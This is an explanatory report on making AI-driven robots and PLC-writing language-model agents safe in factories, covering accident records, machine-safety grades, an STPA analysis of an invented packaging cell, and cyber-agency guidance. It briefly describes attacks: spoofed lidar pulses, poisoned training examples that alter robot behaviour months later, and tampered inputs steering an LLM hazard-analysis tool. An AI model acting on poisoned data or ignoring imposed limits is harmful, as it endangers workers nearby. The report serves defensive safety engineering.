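# Safety and Security of AI Agents That Sense and Operate Industrial Machinery

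## What these agents are and how industrial machinery is kept safe

An embodied agent is an AI system that senses a physical setting, decides what to do, and acts on that setting through a robot or a machine. In factories and warehouses, such agents now sort parts, load machine tools and carry crates. Researchers are connecting others to the control systems that set temperatures, speeds and schedules. People often work within reach of the equipment, and two established disciplines, machine safety and industrial cybersecurity, are meant to protect them. Both were developed for equipment whose behaviour engineers could specify in advance. Engineers cannot do this for an agent built on a learned model, which causes most of the difficulty in keeping such agents safe.

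Many industrial robots are not embodied agents. A welding arm that repeats a taught path senses very little and decides nothing. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from a panel of automotive and robotics engineers, distinguishes automation, which follows predefined sequences in a structured place, from autonomy, which makes decisions that depend on context in a less structured one.

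### Once round the loop

One example is AEON, a wheeled humanoid robot from the Swiss-based firm Hexagon Robotics that BMW is testing at its car plant in Leipzig. According to BMWBLOG's *Inside BMW's Humanoid Robot Reveal* (2026), it has 22 sensors, including cameras, infrared sensors, microphones and time-of-flight sensors, which measure distance by timing a pulse of light.

A robot of this kind uses software to turn sensor readings into an estimate of where it is, where the part lies and what else is nearby. It then chooses its next movement, and motors in its wheels and arms carry out the movement. It senses again to find out what the movement did and whether anything else has changed, such as the part slipping or somebody walking up to the bench. It bases its next decision on the new readings, and the cycle repeats many times a second.

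When an agent uses sensor readings to control real motors, physical dynamics can amplify a mistake before anything corrects it, as Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in embodied AI. AEON drives at up to 2.5 metres per second, a jogging pace. At that speed, if its software acts on a camera image 0.2 seconds old, the robot has moved half a metre since the camera took the image.

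The loop also makes it hard to judge a command by reading it. "Close the gripper" is harmless when a metal bracket is between the fingers, but it injures someone when their hand is there. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey from a group of Chinese laboratories, calls this the action-consequence gap. The same command has different physical results in different states, so nobody can tell from the command alone whether it is acceptable. The filters that keep a chatbot from producing harmful text are little help with this. As Feng and colleagues note, an instruction without harmful words can still lead to a hazardous movement, and a text filter does not check whether the movement respects the limits of the hardware or the room.

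### Three forms of agent

The first form is a robot controlled by a vision-language-action (VLA) model. The model takes in camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs robot movements directly, which Li and colleagues describe as translating intent into joint positions. Older robot software keeps perception and planning in separate modules that a tester can examine one at a time, while an end-to-end model merges them. Li and colleagues say that merging them improves efficiency but makes the system harder to interpret and more expensive to validate after development. Teaching a robot can also be quick. BMWBLOG reports that the AEON robot can learn to do a task by itself from 20 demonstrations. A plant could therefore change what a robot does far more often than it changes a conventional robot cell.

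A second form is a language-model agent that has no body of its own but sets values on a programmable logic controller (PLC), the rugged computer that reads a machine's sensors and switches its motors, valves and heaters. A PLC repeatedly runs a short program that reads the inputs, works through the logic and writes the outputs. Engineers leave certain values in that program adjustable, such as a target temperature or a conveyor speed, and the agent changes those. *Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides industrial agents into software-based ones, which work mainly in digital systems, and embodied ones, which have a physical carrier such as a robot or a machine tool. An agent writing to a PLC has features of both, since it only writes a number to a memory register, but changing that number can make the plant heat a vessel. It still meets the definition of an embodied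 agent because it senses through the plant's instruments and acts through the plant's heaters and valves.

Its mistakes can be harder to notice than a robot's. A robot arm swinging the wrong way is visible at once, but a target temperature set 40 degrees too high may take an hour to cause a pressure problem, with nothing visibly wrong in the meantime. Ren and colleagues judge that existing methods remain limited in this kind of work, which involves process decisions and control. The models are probabilistic, and without a reliable check before execution, a bad output can damage equipment or halt production.

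The third form, the supervisory agent, directs several machines. *Agent Manufacturing* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example that mixes existing products with near-future ones. A customer orders plastic housings for a medical device. One agent plans the process and queries a scheduling agent about when the part can be made. The scheduling agent negotiates with agents that represent individual presses and machining cells, finds that the best press already has a job at that time, and resolves the conflict by splitting one job across two machines.

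Factories have used cooperating software agents before, but Zhang describes those agents as having thin autonomy, because a designer fixed the messages, the negotiation rules and the objective, and each agent could only choose within them. Agents built on large language models have what Zhang calls thick autonomy. They can express a need the designer never listed, or propose a workaround for a tool that has failed in a new way. The older field largely solved its safety problem by restricting the messages agents could exchange, but that solution does not carry over because buyers are paying for the open-endedness. Supervising several machines also adds a hazard that a single machine does not have. Sending a driverless truck into a loading bay is acceptable, and so is starting the robot arm that serves the bay, but doing both at once may trap a person walking beside the truck.

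The three forms are at very different stages of development. Zhang cites a survey of language-model and similar agents in industrial automation. In that survey, 75 percent of the systems were at technology readiness levels 4 to 6, which range roughly from laboratory validation to demonstration in a realistic setting. Only 9.1 percent came with evidence oriented towards deployment.

### How engineers have made machinery safe until now

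The oldest method is a guard, which is a fence, cover or cage that keeps people away from the moving part. People have to get in to clear jams and change tools, so guards have doors with interlocks. An interlock is a rule built into a machine that prevents an operation while a dangerous condition holds, such as the door being open. Machines also carry emergency stops, the red buttons on a yellow background. These are a last resort because they do nothing until a person notices the danger and reaches the button.

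Stopping the motor when the door opens is a safety function, one whose failure can directly raise the risk of injury. In a typical design, opening the door separates two electrical contacts. A small safety controller detects the change and releases two heavy switches wired one after the other in the motor's supply, so either switch alone can cut the power. If a wire breaks, the controller responds as it would to an open door and stops the machine unnecessarily, but nobody is harmed. If both switches have welded shut, the motor keeps turning when the door opens. Engineers call this a dangerous failure, and it is the only kind the grading system counts.

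The grades come from ISO 13849, the international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls. It gives each safety function a performance level (PL) from a to e, based on the function's average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. The right-hand column below converts the limits for each level into years of continuous running.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | About one failure in |
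|---|---|---|
| a | from 0.00001 to under 0.0001 | 1 to 11 years |
| b | from 0.000003 to under 0.00001 | 11 to 38 years |
| c | from 0.000001 to under 0.000003 | 38 to 114 years |
| d | from 0.0000001 to under 0.000001 | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | from 0.00000001 to under 0.0000001 | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

The designer first determines the required grade from how serious the injury would be, how often people come near the hazard, and whether they could avoid it. Grade e is required if the hazard could maim someone, workers face it often, and they could hardly avoid it. The designer then shows that the circuit reaches the required grade, based on manufacturers' data about how long each component lasts, whether one fault can defeat the function, how well the circuit detects its own faults, and whether a single cause such as heat could disable both halves together. ISO 10218, the standard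 for industrial robots last revised in 2025, builds on the same grades.

All of this depends on behaviour that engineers can predict and test. A tester can open the door, watch the motor stop, and expect the same result tomorrow. The component data are useful because thousands of identical switches wear out in much the same way. A learned model's errors come instead from its inputs, such as a new lamp over the bench or an unusually shiny part, so an error rate measured in one hall may not hold in another, or in the same hall in winter. Zhang's comparison of manufacturing approaches lists validation under ISO 13849 and the related but broader IEC 61508 as the method for conventional smart factories, but lists "open research problem" for factories that agents coordinate. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, likewise says in its outlook *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026*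 that AI-based autonomy makes testing, validation and human oversight more complex.

One response is to leave the graded functions in separate hardware and let the agent act freely inside the fence. This works well for a fixed arm and should probably be the default. It is harder to do with machines designed to move through spaces built for people. Even cutting the power, the basic remedy, can be unsafe. A two-legged robot without power falls over, possibly onto the person it stopped to protect. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that an immediate stop can itself be hazardous when a robot is balancing, bearing a load or in physical contact with something.

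### Safety and security

Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of physical harm, whatever the cause. Security is protection against deliberate interference with systems and data. Feng and colleagues mention that Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both. English-speaking organizations have long assigned them to separate departments with different training.

Some mobile robots find obstacles with a lidar, a sensor that sweeps a laser beam and measures distance from the returning light. A stray reflection from a polished steel panel can make the lidar report clear floor where a worker is standing, so the robot keeps driving and injures the worker. An attacker could cause the same injury by timing laser pulses to produce the same false reading. The agent receives the same data in both cases. Feng and colleagues use these two causes to show why safety and security converge once software can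 move things, since the laser attack is both a security incident and a safety incident.

The causes still matter for the choice of protection. Against stray reflections, an engineer can add a second sensor and reason from probability. If each sensor goes blind briefly once in a thousand hours, and the causes are independent, both will very rarely be blind together. An attacker can blind both, and will choose a moment when it matters. A performance level, however high, therefore does not measure resistance to attack. Equally, even a perfectly defended network does not prevent stray reflections from a polished panel.

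### What is running in late 2026

The International Federation of Robotics counted 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9 percent more than in 2024 (*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, 2026). Factories installed over 600,000 robots in 2025, 59 percent of them in China, and the federation forecasts 655,000 installations for 2026. The count does not separate robots that run on learned models from those that repeat a program.

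Humanoids are the most visible of the newer machines. In its first tally, the federation counted about 7,000 sold worldwide in 2025 for industrial and professional service use, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026). Many went to research institutions or to companies that wanted them to generate training data. Carmakers, among the most eager early buyers, had single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers in a plant. Other counts are much higher. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*, a commentary by a writer at the analysis firm CLS Marketwatch, puts shipments within China alone at about 18,000 for 2025. The federation excludes consumer and military models, which may explain part of the difference.

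In January 2026, Siemens and the British company Humanoid reported that a wheeled robot Humanoid tested at Siemens' electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany, lifted 60 plastic crates an hour onto a conveyor, with a success rate above 90 percent. According to Gasgoo's *"Cyber Workers" Building Cars* (2026), a trade report on an update from Xiaomi, humanoids at Xiaomi's car plant have a 98 percent success rate at a station that fits self-tapping nuts, one percentage point below human workers, and a 90 percent rate when sorting console covers and folding bins.

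The fullest description is of Kuavo, a humanoid robot from the Chinese firm Leju Robotics, at the wheel-bearing maker ZhaoFeng. City News Service reports that 15 robots at 15 workstations ran for about 1,000 hours over a year, handled more than 60,000 parts and succeeded more than 98 percent of the time. These figures come through the commentator, not directly from either company. The 1,000 hours are probably the total for the whole group. In that case the robots handled about one part a minute, which roughly fits the stated loading cycle of 35 to 40 seconds, but each robot worked fewer than 70 hours in the year. If each robot ran for 1,000 hours, it handled only about one part every 15 minutes. A skilled worker takes about 15 seconds for the same job, and a fixed robot arm can take 10. ZhaoFeng uses the humanoids because they can handle more than ten types of part. Training them took about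 15,000 practice grasps, plus repeated retraining to cope with oil stains, changing light and people walking past.

At 40 seconds a cycle, a robot with a 98 percent success rate fails nearly twice an hour, while a safety function at performance level d must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The robot's figure counts all failures, dangerous or not, and most failed grasps presumably just drop a bearing ring on the floor. Even so, no published success rate for these robots is close to what an engineer would need to rely on the agent itself to keep people safe.

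BMW's pilot at Spartanburg, South Carolina, has the best first-hand documentation. The numbers widely repeated on trade sites come from a BMW Group press release of February 2026. Over ten months in 2025, Figure 02, a humanoid robot from the American company Figure AI, placed sheet-metal parts for welding. It moved more than 90,000 parts in around 1,250 operating hours, about one every 50 seconds, and contributed to more than 30,000 cars. BMW says the pilot confirmed that humanoids can do such work safely, but gives no count of failed placements, interventions or incidents. Even if nobody was hurt, 1,250 hours is only enough to rule out, with 95 percent confidence, injury rates above roughly one per 400 hours. *BMW's New Robot Is Sorting Car Parts in South Carolina* (Boeriu, 2026) reports that a successor, Figure 03, has since started putting parts in sequence for the assembly line at the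 same plant.

The pilot phase with AEON began in Leipzig in June 2026, in battery assembly and component production, according to the German news agency report *BMW erprobt humanoide Roboter in Produktion* (2026). BMWBLOG had reported a plan to have two robots in production by the end of the year. *BMW Aktie* (2026), an article on a German investor site, found no confirmation from the company that it has met that target. BMW's own release does not mention how the company protects people around the 60-kilogram machine, which moves at jogging pace. The only available account, *BMW mete robots humanoides en su planta de Leipzig* in the popular Spanish outlet OKDIARIO, says that AEON works in separate zones behind safety barriers.

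## Finding the ways people could be hurt

Safety barriers, like those reportedly around BMW's robot in Leipzig, protect against dangers that somebody has already identified, so engineers have to look for dangers before they install anything. Accident records are a sensible place to start because they show what people were doing when a robot hurt them, though most of those robots are of an older kind.

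### What people were doing when robots hurt them

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths involving robots in the national register of workplace deaths. In 34 cases the robot was fixed in place, and in 32 it was moving under its own power when it hit or crushed the worker. At least 24 of the deaths happened during maintenance. When the maintenance task was recorded, it was mostly clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or tracing a fault. The maintenance share rose from 42 percent in the first half of the period to 73 percent in the second, but descriptions in the register became longer from 2011, so better record-keeping may explain part of the rise.

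Two American cases show how this happens. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, which relays an official accident report, describes a worker who adjusted a sensor inside a robot cell in 2018 and asked the operator to restart the equipment to check the repair. The worker watched two complete cycles, stepped in during the third, and died when the robot came down. The same register's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* describes a worker who went inside a machine in 2019 to troubleshoot a laser and closed the interlocked door. Closing the door satisfied the interlock even though the worker was inside.

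Similar deaths keep occurring. Shizuoka Labour Bureau's *死亡災害発生状況(1月把握分)* (2026) records the January 2026 death of an agency worker in Japan who had leaned between a transfer robot and a welding jig to check the equipment in June 2025. In September 2026 a man in his forties died after a robot crushed him at a food factory in Goseong, South Korea. Seoul Shinmun's *로봇에 압착된 40대 작업자 끝내 숨져* (2026) reports that he and a colleague had gone under a stalled packing robot. Police think the colleague came out, assumed the man had too, and restarted the robot. Seol (2026), in *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망*, reports instead that the man was tidying goods on a pallet during a loading test, after the order to leave the area. In both accounts, someone restarted the robot while he was still inside.

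Sometimes a protective device is present but switched off. A lawsuit over a death at a Stellantis engine plant in Michigan in April 2025 alleges that someone used a special key to bypass a parts washer's safety mechanism, allowing a mechanic to work on the washer while the robot arm serving it could still move. Novosti's *ROBOT UBIO RADNIKA*, citing The Detroit News, adds that the washer's supplier blames Stellantis's working procedures.

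Non-fatal injuries depend on the type of robot. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) covers 77 accidents from the severe injury reports that the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, collected between 2015 and 2022. Fixed robots mainly amputated fingers and broke bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots mainly broke legs and feet. A wheeled robot with two arms could cause either kind of injury.

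The largest dataset covers mostly minor injuries. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,076 claims, one of them for a death. About 85 percent involved no more than a week off work. Annual claims fell by 51 percent over the period, and the researchers think newer safety standards may be part of the reason. They classed three quarters of the claims as collaborative, but they applied that label to uses such as assembly, material handling and welding, so it probably includes many conventional robot arms.

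The 41 deaths Layne counted average fewer than two a year, a small fraction of the 5,070 US work deaths of all kinds that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries Summary, 2024* (2026) counts in a single year. However, few people work within reach of a robot, and none of these studies measures how many hours they spend there, so the figures cannot show how dangerous an hour beside a robot is.

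### The man and the box

In the best-known case, also from Goseong, a robot at a vegetable packing plant killed a man in November 2023. He worked for the company that installed the robot and was there to check whether it worked. The Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident* reported that police believed the sensor had identified him as a box. The story spread as an early example of AI killing someone by mistake.

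Police rejected that account a day later. CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023) quotes the head of investigations as saying that the machine was not an AI robot and simply moved boxes onto pallets. A second official said it was "clearly not" a case of a robot confusing a human with a box. Camera footage showed the man near the robot holding a box, which probably triggered the machine. Police had not yet ruled out a technical defect.

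None of the cases above is known to have involved a learned model. Police ruled one out for the 2023 machine, and Layne judged that most of the US deaths involved traditional industrial robots. The reports on the other cases do not mention learned software. This is weak evidence that agents are safe, because the American studies end between 2017 and 2022, before VLA-controlled robots reached production lines. The official injury codes also have no separate category for robots or the software that runs them, so the statistics may not show when a learned model was involved in an injury.

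The old record of deaths is still relevant to the new machines, because most of the people in Layne's study died doing the kind of work needed when a robot fails. If a person has to deal with each failure, a robot that fails nearly twice an hour will bring someone within its reach about 14 times in an eight-hour shift.

### Looking for dangerous commands

A common way to analyse a machine is to ask how each of its parts could break, but that method would probably miss the 2023 accident. If the official's account is right, the sensor detected a box, as its makers intended, and the arm went to fetch it. Slides from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, give the Mars Polar Lander as another example. The sensors on the spacecraft's legs gave false signals of a touchdown as the legs unfolded, and the software switched off the engines 40 metres above the ground. No component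 had failed, but the engineers had not listed the false signals in the software's requirements.

Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding potential accidents of this kind. It treats an accident as a failure of control, in which a person or computer gives a command that is wrong in the circumstances or fails to give one that is needed. The main manual is Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), whose appendices contain example hazards, diagrams and tables that a newcomer can adapt.

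This example uses an invented packaging cell, where a machine presses a heated head down onto trays of food to seal film over them. The machine is big enough for a person to step inside through an interlocked side door. A light curtain, a row of infrared beams between two posts, covers the opening where the trays go in. If the door opens or anything interrupts a beam, a safety controller cuts the power to the machine's drive.

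A wheeled robot with two arms, run by a VLA model, takes trays from a cart and places them through the opening. While its arms are inside, they interrupt the beams, so the head cannot move. Once the arms are clear, the robot sends a "tray loaded" signal and a PLC starts the next cycle. A language-model supervisor reads the order list and the machine's counters, and sets the machine's speed by writing a number to the PLC. A human operator brings film, clears jams and restarts the machine.

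The analyst first lists what nobody is willing to lose, which here means a person's life or health, the equipment, and the day's production. The analyst then lists the hazards, which are states of the cell that lead to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. One hazard in this cell is that the sealing head moves while part of a person is underneath it. Another is that the robot moves with enough force to injure someone within reach.

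**A control diagram shows who controls what.** It has a box for each person or device that gives commands, an arrow down for every command and an arrow up for all the information that comes back. Drawing it can reveal a problem before any further analysis. In this cell, the supervisor receives orders and tray counts but no information about people, so it can't take into account whether somebody is beside a press when it sets the press's speed.

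**Whether giving or withholding a command is dangerous depends on the circumstances.** Thomas (2013), a set of teaching slides, lists four ways commands can lead to harm: a command that safety requires is missing, an unsafe command is given, a command comes too early or too late, or a command stops too soon or lasts too long. Training slides from IPA, a Japanese government agency for information technology, recommend recording four things for every dangerous command: who or what gives it, whether the problem is giving or withholding it, what the command is, and in what circumstances it causes harm. In their example, a computer causes harm by closing a chemical reactor's water valve while the catalyst valve is open, though closing the water valve at other times is harmless.

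| Who gives the command, and what it is | Dangerous if given when... | Dangerous if withheld when... | Dangerous if early, late or out of order | Dangerous if stopped too soon or held too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA model: move the arms | a worker's hand or head is in the opening | an arm is pinning someone against the frame | the arm swings back just as a worker steps in to help | the arms stop supporting a tray over someone's foot |
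| Robot: signal "tray loaded" | someone is inside the machine with the door shut | the machine stands idle and a worker goes in to find out why | the tray is not yet seated, so it jams and a worker goes in | the signal stays on, so the machine starts as soon as a worker resets it |
| Supervisor: raise the machine speed | the head could no longer stop before a hand reaches it | no injury found | the change takes effect on the first cycle after a jam, when the operator expects a slow one | a temporary catch-up speed continues into the next shift |
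| Safety controller: cut power to the drive | the head sinks under its own weight onto a hand | a worker opens the door and the head keeps moving | the head is still moving when the hand arrives | power returns when the door swings shut behind a worker |
| Operator: restart the machine | a colleague is still inside | no injury found | the robot has not yet moved back from the opening | the operator tapes the button down to avoid repeated stops |

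The entry on raising the speed is easy to miss because every component still works and the new speed may be well within what the machine can physically do. Engineers place a light curtain far enough from the moving part for the machine to stop before a hand gets there. If the supervisor doubles the speed to meet an order, the head may need longer to stop, which would leave the curtain too close.

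For each dangerous command, the analyst looks for the chain of events that could produce it. According to Thomas, everyone and everything that gives commands works from a process model, a picture of the current state of the equipment, and accidents often happen when that picture is wrong. For example, if an operator steps inside to clear a jam and pulls the door shut, the door switch reads closed and the light curtain reads clear, so the PLC's program treats the machine as empty. The 2019 accident followed the same pattern. In Goseong in 2026, a colleague apparently had the wrong picture, and STPA handles both cases in the same way.

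Newcomers often get stuck at this stage. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a fixed form for writing the scenarios, partly so that a reviewer can find the gaps. The analyst then turns each scenario into a requirement. For the person inside the machine, the requirement might be that nobody enters without first locking the power supply off with a personal padlock, a practice known as lockout, which Layne recommends for unusual work on robots. For the supervisor, it might be that the speed never exceeds the one engineers assumed when they positioned the light curtain.

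### How well the method suits a learned agent

Feng and colleagues group STPA with older functional safety methods, which focus on hardware and basic software. They treat dangerous decisions by an agent as a newer problem with less settled methods. *RL-STPA* (2026), however, adapts STPA to reinforcement learning, where a controller learns by trial and reward. It argues that examining control rather than broken parts suits systems whose behaviour emerges from training, although analysts have to reinterpret the steps for a neural network.

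Both views are partly right. The table does not depend on how the VLA model works, because an arm that moves into an occupied opening is dangerous whether the cause is a bad camera, an odd instruction or something no one will ever identify. Finding the cause is much harder. Nobody can read through a neural network and list the circumstances in which it will make a particular mistake, so the explanations for the learned parts of the cell will always be incomplete. It is therefore safer to base requirements on the dangerous commands than on a list of reasons why the model might give them.

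Language models can also draft such tables, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that does so. The hazards it finds include a report being emailed with unresolved errors and a tampered equipment description influencing the whole analysis. A model's draft can help widen the search for hazards, but the person who signs it needs to have seen the machine in person, because a missing row is hard to notice in a neat table.

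### What a learned agent adds

**Instructions that look harmless can cause harm.** Feng and colleagues give the example "clean the spill". If the spill is water, the robot can wipe it up. If it is a flammable solvent next to a heated sealing head, wiping could spread it towards the heat. The danger depends on a fact the speaker did not mention and may not know. A long task can also go wrong even when each step seems reasonable. If a manager tells the supervisor to catch up on the afternoon's orders, the supervisor might raise the machine's speed and bring forward the next batch, leaving the operator to change the film in a hurry beside a faster machine.

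**Errors can look plausible.** A simple circuit can detect a broken wire, but a VLA model that misreads a scene still outputs an ordinary movement, at an ordinary speed, towards a place where a tray might well go. Feng and colleagues describe systems that keep operating on a consistent but false picture of the world. Control Engineering's *How to create a physical AI security, safety framework*, by the functional safety engineer Sunil Doddi, describes a simple way this can happen. People know that a car still exists after it turns a corner, but an AI system may treat it as gone once it leaves the sensor's range. In the packaging cell, if the operator crouches behind the tray cart to pick something up, the robot might treat that patch of floor as free.

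**Behaviour can change with an update.** A conventional machine behaves much as it did last month unless a part has worn or somebody has changed the program. Retraining a VLA model, however, can change how a robot moves in situations the developer did not mean to affect. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that evidence about one configuration does not automatically hold after a material change, which can be a new tool or a recalibrated camera as well as new software. An update can also reach every robot on a site at once, whereas a worn brake affects only one machine. In Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026), Juraj Janosik of the security company ESET recommends releasing updates in stages and keeping a way to restore the previous version.

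**Many actions are impossible to undo.** A crushed hand can't be reversed the way a deleted file can be restored from a backup. The mistake that causes an injury may also happen some time before anyone can see that something is wrong. The robot might grip a tray slightly off-centre at the cart, and the tray might not slip until the arms are stretched out over the operator's feet. By then, the robot may drop the tray whether it stops or continues. The grip should be checked before the robot lifts the tray, so the analyst should mark the points in a task after which there is no safe way back.

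### Faults that cross from software to hardware

The hardest scenarios to find are those where a fault in one part of the system causes another part to injure someone. Feng and colleagues organise these scenarios with a four-layer model. The right-hand column applies the model to the packaging cell.

| Layer | What it contains | In the packaging cell |
|---|---|---|
| Physical interaction | Sensors, motors, power supply and low-level wiring | Cameras, arm joints, wheels, door switch, light curtain |
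| System and middleware | Operating system, drivers and the software that passes messages between programs | The software that carries camera images and movement commands around the robot |
| Algorithm and decision | Perception, planning and control, including large models | The VLA model and the language-model supervisor |
| Cloud, edge and data | Training data, remote servers and updates | The demonstrations that taught the robot, and the service that sends it new versions |

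A software fault can affect hardware without any program crashing. Feng and colleagues cite studies in which small delays in perception, planning or control made a robot deviate from its path without triggering its protective functions. In the cell, movement commands might arrive slightly late because the robot's computer is busy uploading a log file. Each command is valid, but the arm carries it out after the operator has moved.

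A mechanical fault can also cause the model to make errors. If vibration loosens a camera bracket, every image shifts a little. The VLA model still recognises the trays but places them three centimetres too far left, and the machine starts to jam. The first visible sign of the loose bracket is an operator opening the door several times an hour to clear jams. An engineer who checks only the model or only the sealing machine will miss the cause, because the model has no fault and the machine shows only bent trays.

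Feng and colleagues argue that the main risk in such cases comes more from mismatched assumptions between modules than from a defective module. For example, a person detector might meet its accuracy target but still miss gloved hands, which are the ones most likely to be near the sealing head. Attackers can also exploit the connections between modules, for instance by planting training examples that change the robot's behavior months later.

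The survey presents its four layers as one of several useful divisions. They work well alongside STPA, because the table of dangerous commands lists what must not happen and an analyst can then look for causes in each layer. If the supervisor raises the speed too far, for example, each layer might contain a cause. A worn sensor could under-report the current speed, or the message software could deliver an old setting after a newer one. The language model could misread a rush order. Or the supplier could replace the language model overnight with a version that doesn't reliably follow the speed limit in its instructions.

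## Deciding what the agent may command

Engineers try to set an agent's authority outside the agent, by deciding which commands can reach the equipment and what must happen before they do. For example, a PLC that rejects speeds above a limit still enforces that limit if a language model ignores its instructions or is replaced by another version. The agent can advise, propose actions for a person to approve, act alone within fixed limits, or control the equipment directly. A plant chooses among these options for each command, so the same agent may issue some commands alone and need approval for others.

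### From advice to direct control

An agent that only advises reads data and writes messages to people. In the packaging cell, the supervisor could notice that jams have doubled since Monday and suggest that a technician check the robot's camera bracket. If it is wrong, the technician loses ten minutes. The agent needs no connection that could change a setting, which gives an attacker less to exploit. The drawback is that somebody has to read every suggestion and do the work. Advice can still lead to injuries. An operator who believes the message "the machine is empty" may restart it with a colleague inside, so the supervisor should not advise on whether the machine is empty.

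A person who has to approve each proposal can notice things the agent's sensors miss, such as a mechanic working behind the machine. Approval suits a change to a new film. The supervisor proposes a sealing temperature and pressing time, and the operator checks them against the film supplier's data sheet before accepting. This might happen twice a shift, when the machine is standing still anyway. Approval would not work for the robot's arm movements, which change many times a second. Reviewing proposals also takes up the operator's attention, and people who have approved hundreds of sound ones may stop reading them.

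Machine speed is a good candidate for action within fixed limits. Suppose engineers positioned the light curtain for at most 20 cycles a minute. The PLC could accept any speed from 10 to 20 and reject everything else. The supervisor could then slow the machine when trays run short and speed it up later without waiting for anyone, and the engineers would know the fastest speed their safety analysis has to cover. The limits are difficult to choose and to keep correct. If a worn brake lengthens the stopping time, 20 cycles may no longer be safe, but the PLC will still accept it. Fixed limits also don't account for circumstances such as an arm in the opening, so some commands must also be checked against the machine's state.

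Under direct control, the agent's output goes straight to the motors. The VLA model loads trays this way, and an alternative is hard to see because nobody can list in advance every way a tray might lie on a cart. But any error in the output becomes a movement, so the safeguards have to work without the model, as a fence or a limit on the arms' force does.

The case for giving language models direct control is weaker. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) had a model set the power of two small heaters on a laboratory rig to hold a target temperature despite disturbances. It did about as well as a PID controller, a simple formula that factories have used for decades and that needs very little computing power. The model's control was not fully direct, because software checked each proposed value and sent bad ones back for another try. If the tries run out, control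 passes to a cautious backup policy or a human. The researchers found that the retry loop was critical to the result.

### What the cyber agencies advise

Official advice favours the cautious end of this range. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint guidance from nine cyber, intelligence and police agencies in seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart. Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary and addresses operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water plants, but most of it applies equally well to a packaging line.

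The guidance has four principles:

1. **Understand AI.** Operators should know how it fails in a plant. Its accuracy can drift as the process changes, it can invent plausible readings, and staff who rely on it can lose the skill to run equipment by hand. The agencies suggest training people to check its output against other evidence, including separate sensors and their own senses.
2. **Consider whether to use AI in OT.** An established technology may do the job. The agencies work through a fictional plan to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, with written targets such as 25 percent less downtime and a requirement that false alarms be rare. They also tell operators to demand that suppliers disclose any AI in their products and let the operator switch it off.
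3. **Establish governance and assurance.** This means clear responsibilities, regular audits, and tests on non-production equipment first. Operators should also set performance thresholds below which the plant goes back to working without AI.
4. **Build in oversight and failsafes.** Operators should keep an inventory of AI components and log their inputs and outputs, with an identity for the AI that nobody could confuse with a human user. They also need procedures for bypassing an AI system that fails.

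The agencies map AI uses to the levels of the Purdue model, a common way of dividing a plant's networks, with machinery at the bottom and business offices at the top. The right-hand column applies the model to the packaging cell.

| Level | What it contains | AI uses the agencies list | In the packaging cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, motors and valves | Supplying data to train models or spot deviations | Door switch, drive motor, heater |
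| 1 | Local controllers such as PLCs | Small pre-trained models, for example to detect anomalies | The PLC that starts each cycle |
| 2 | Operator screens and control systems for one line | Predictive models that find early signs of equipment trouble | The operator's screen |
| 3 | Site-wide production systems and data archives | Predicting maintenance, recommending actions to operators | Production schedule, stored jam counts |
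| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that improve workflows or analyse plant data | Customer orders, purchasing |

According to CISA and its partners, predictive models typically run at levels 0 to 3 and large language models at levels 4 and 5, possibly using data exported from the plant. This describes common practice and does not forbid other arrangements. The packaging cell departs from it because its supervisor is a language model that writes to a PLC at level 1. The robot is hard to assign to any level because it has sensors, controllers and a large model in one body.

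The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because the models may be unreliable and can make things up. The supervisor may therefore choose a speed below the limit, but it should have no part in setting the limit.

They warn that AI may respond too slowly for equipment with strict timing, which matters most when the AI takes part in control. Hosting it in the cloud can add delay. If the supervisor needs three seconds to answer and the machine runs at 20 cycles a minute, a whole cycle passes before the answer arrives.

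The agencies advise operators to limit active control by AI "without a human in the loop", citing latency and safety. Although a person is usually slower than a model, the latency reason makes sense if conventional controllers keep the fast work and the AI makes only decisions slow enough for someone to review. The agencies also warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI changes control logic, they recommend using safety thresholds, other sensors or changes of state to create points at which a person can step in. They do not specify how much unsupervised control is acceptable. In a press release summary, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025), one of the co-authors, asks for a human in the loop only for critical decisions.

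CISA and its partners prefer that the plant send data out to the AI rather than give it standing access to the plant network. For example, a computer inside the network might send jam counts and temperatures to an outside server every minute, while the server cannot open a connection into the plant. An attacker who takes over the server can then read the data but cannot reach the machines from there. Where data has to reach business networks, the agencies recommend one-way transfer through a holding area that staff can audit.

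This network choice largely determines the agent's authority. With a strictly one-way link, the supervisor can only advise or propose, and an operator has to enter any new speed by hand. For the supervisor to set the speed itself, a message has to travel back into the plant. The agencies want the plant to approve any such return path and route it through its existing buffer zone between networks.

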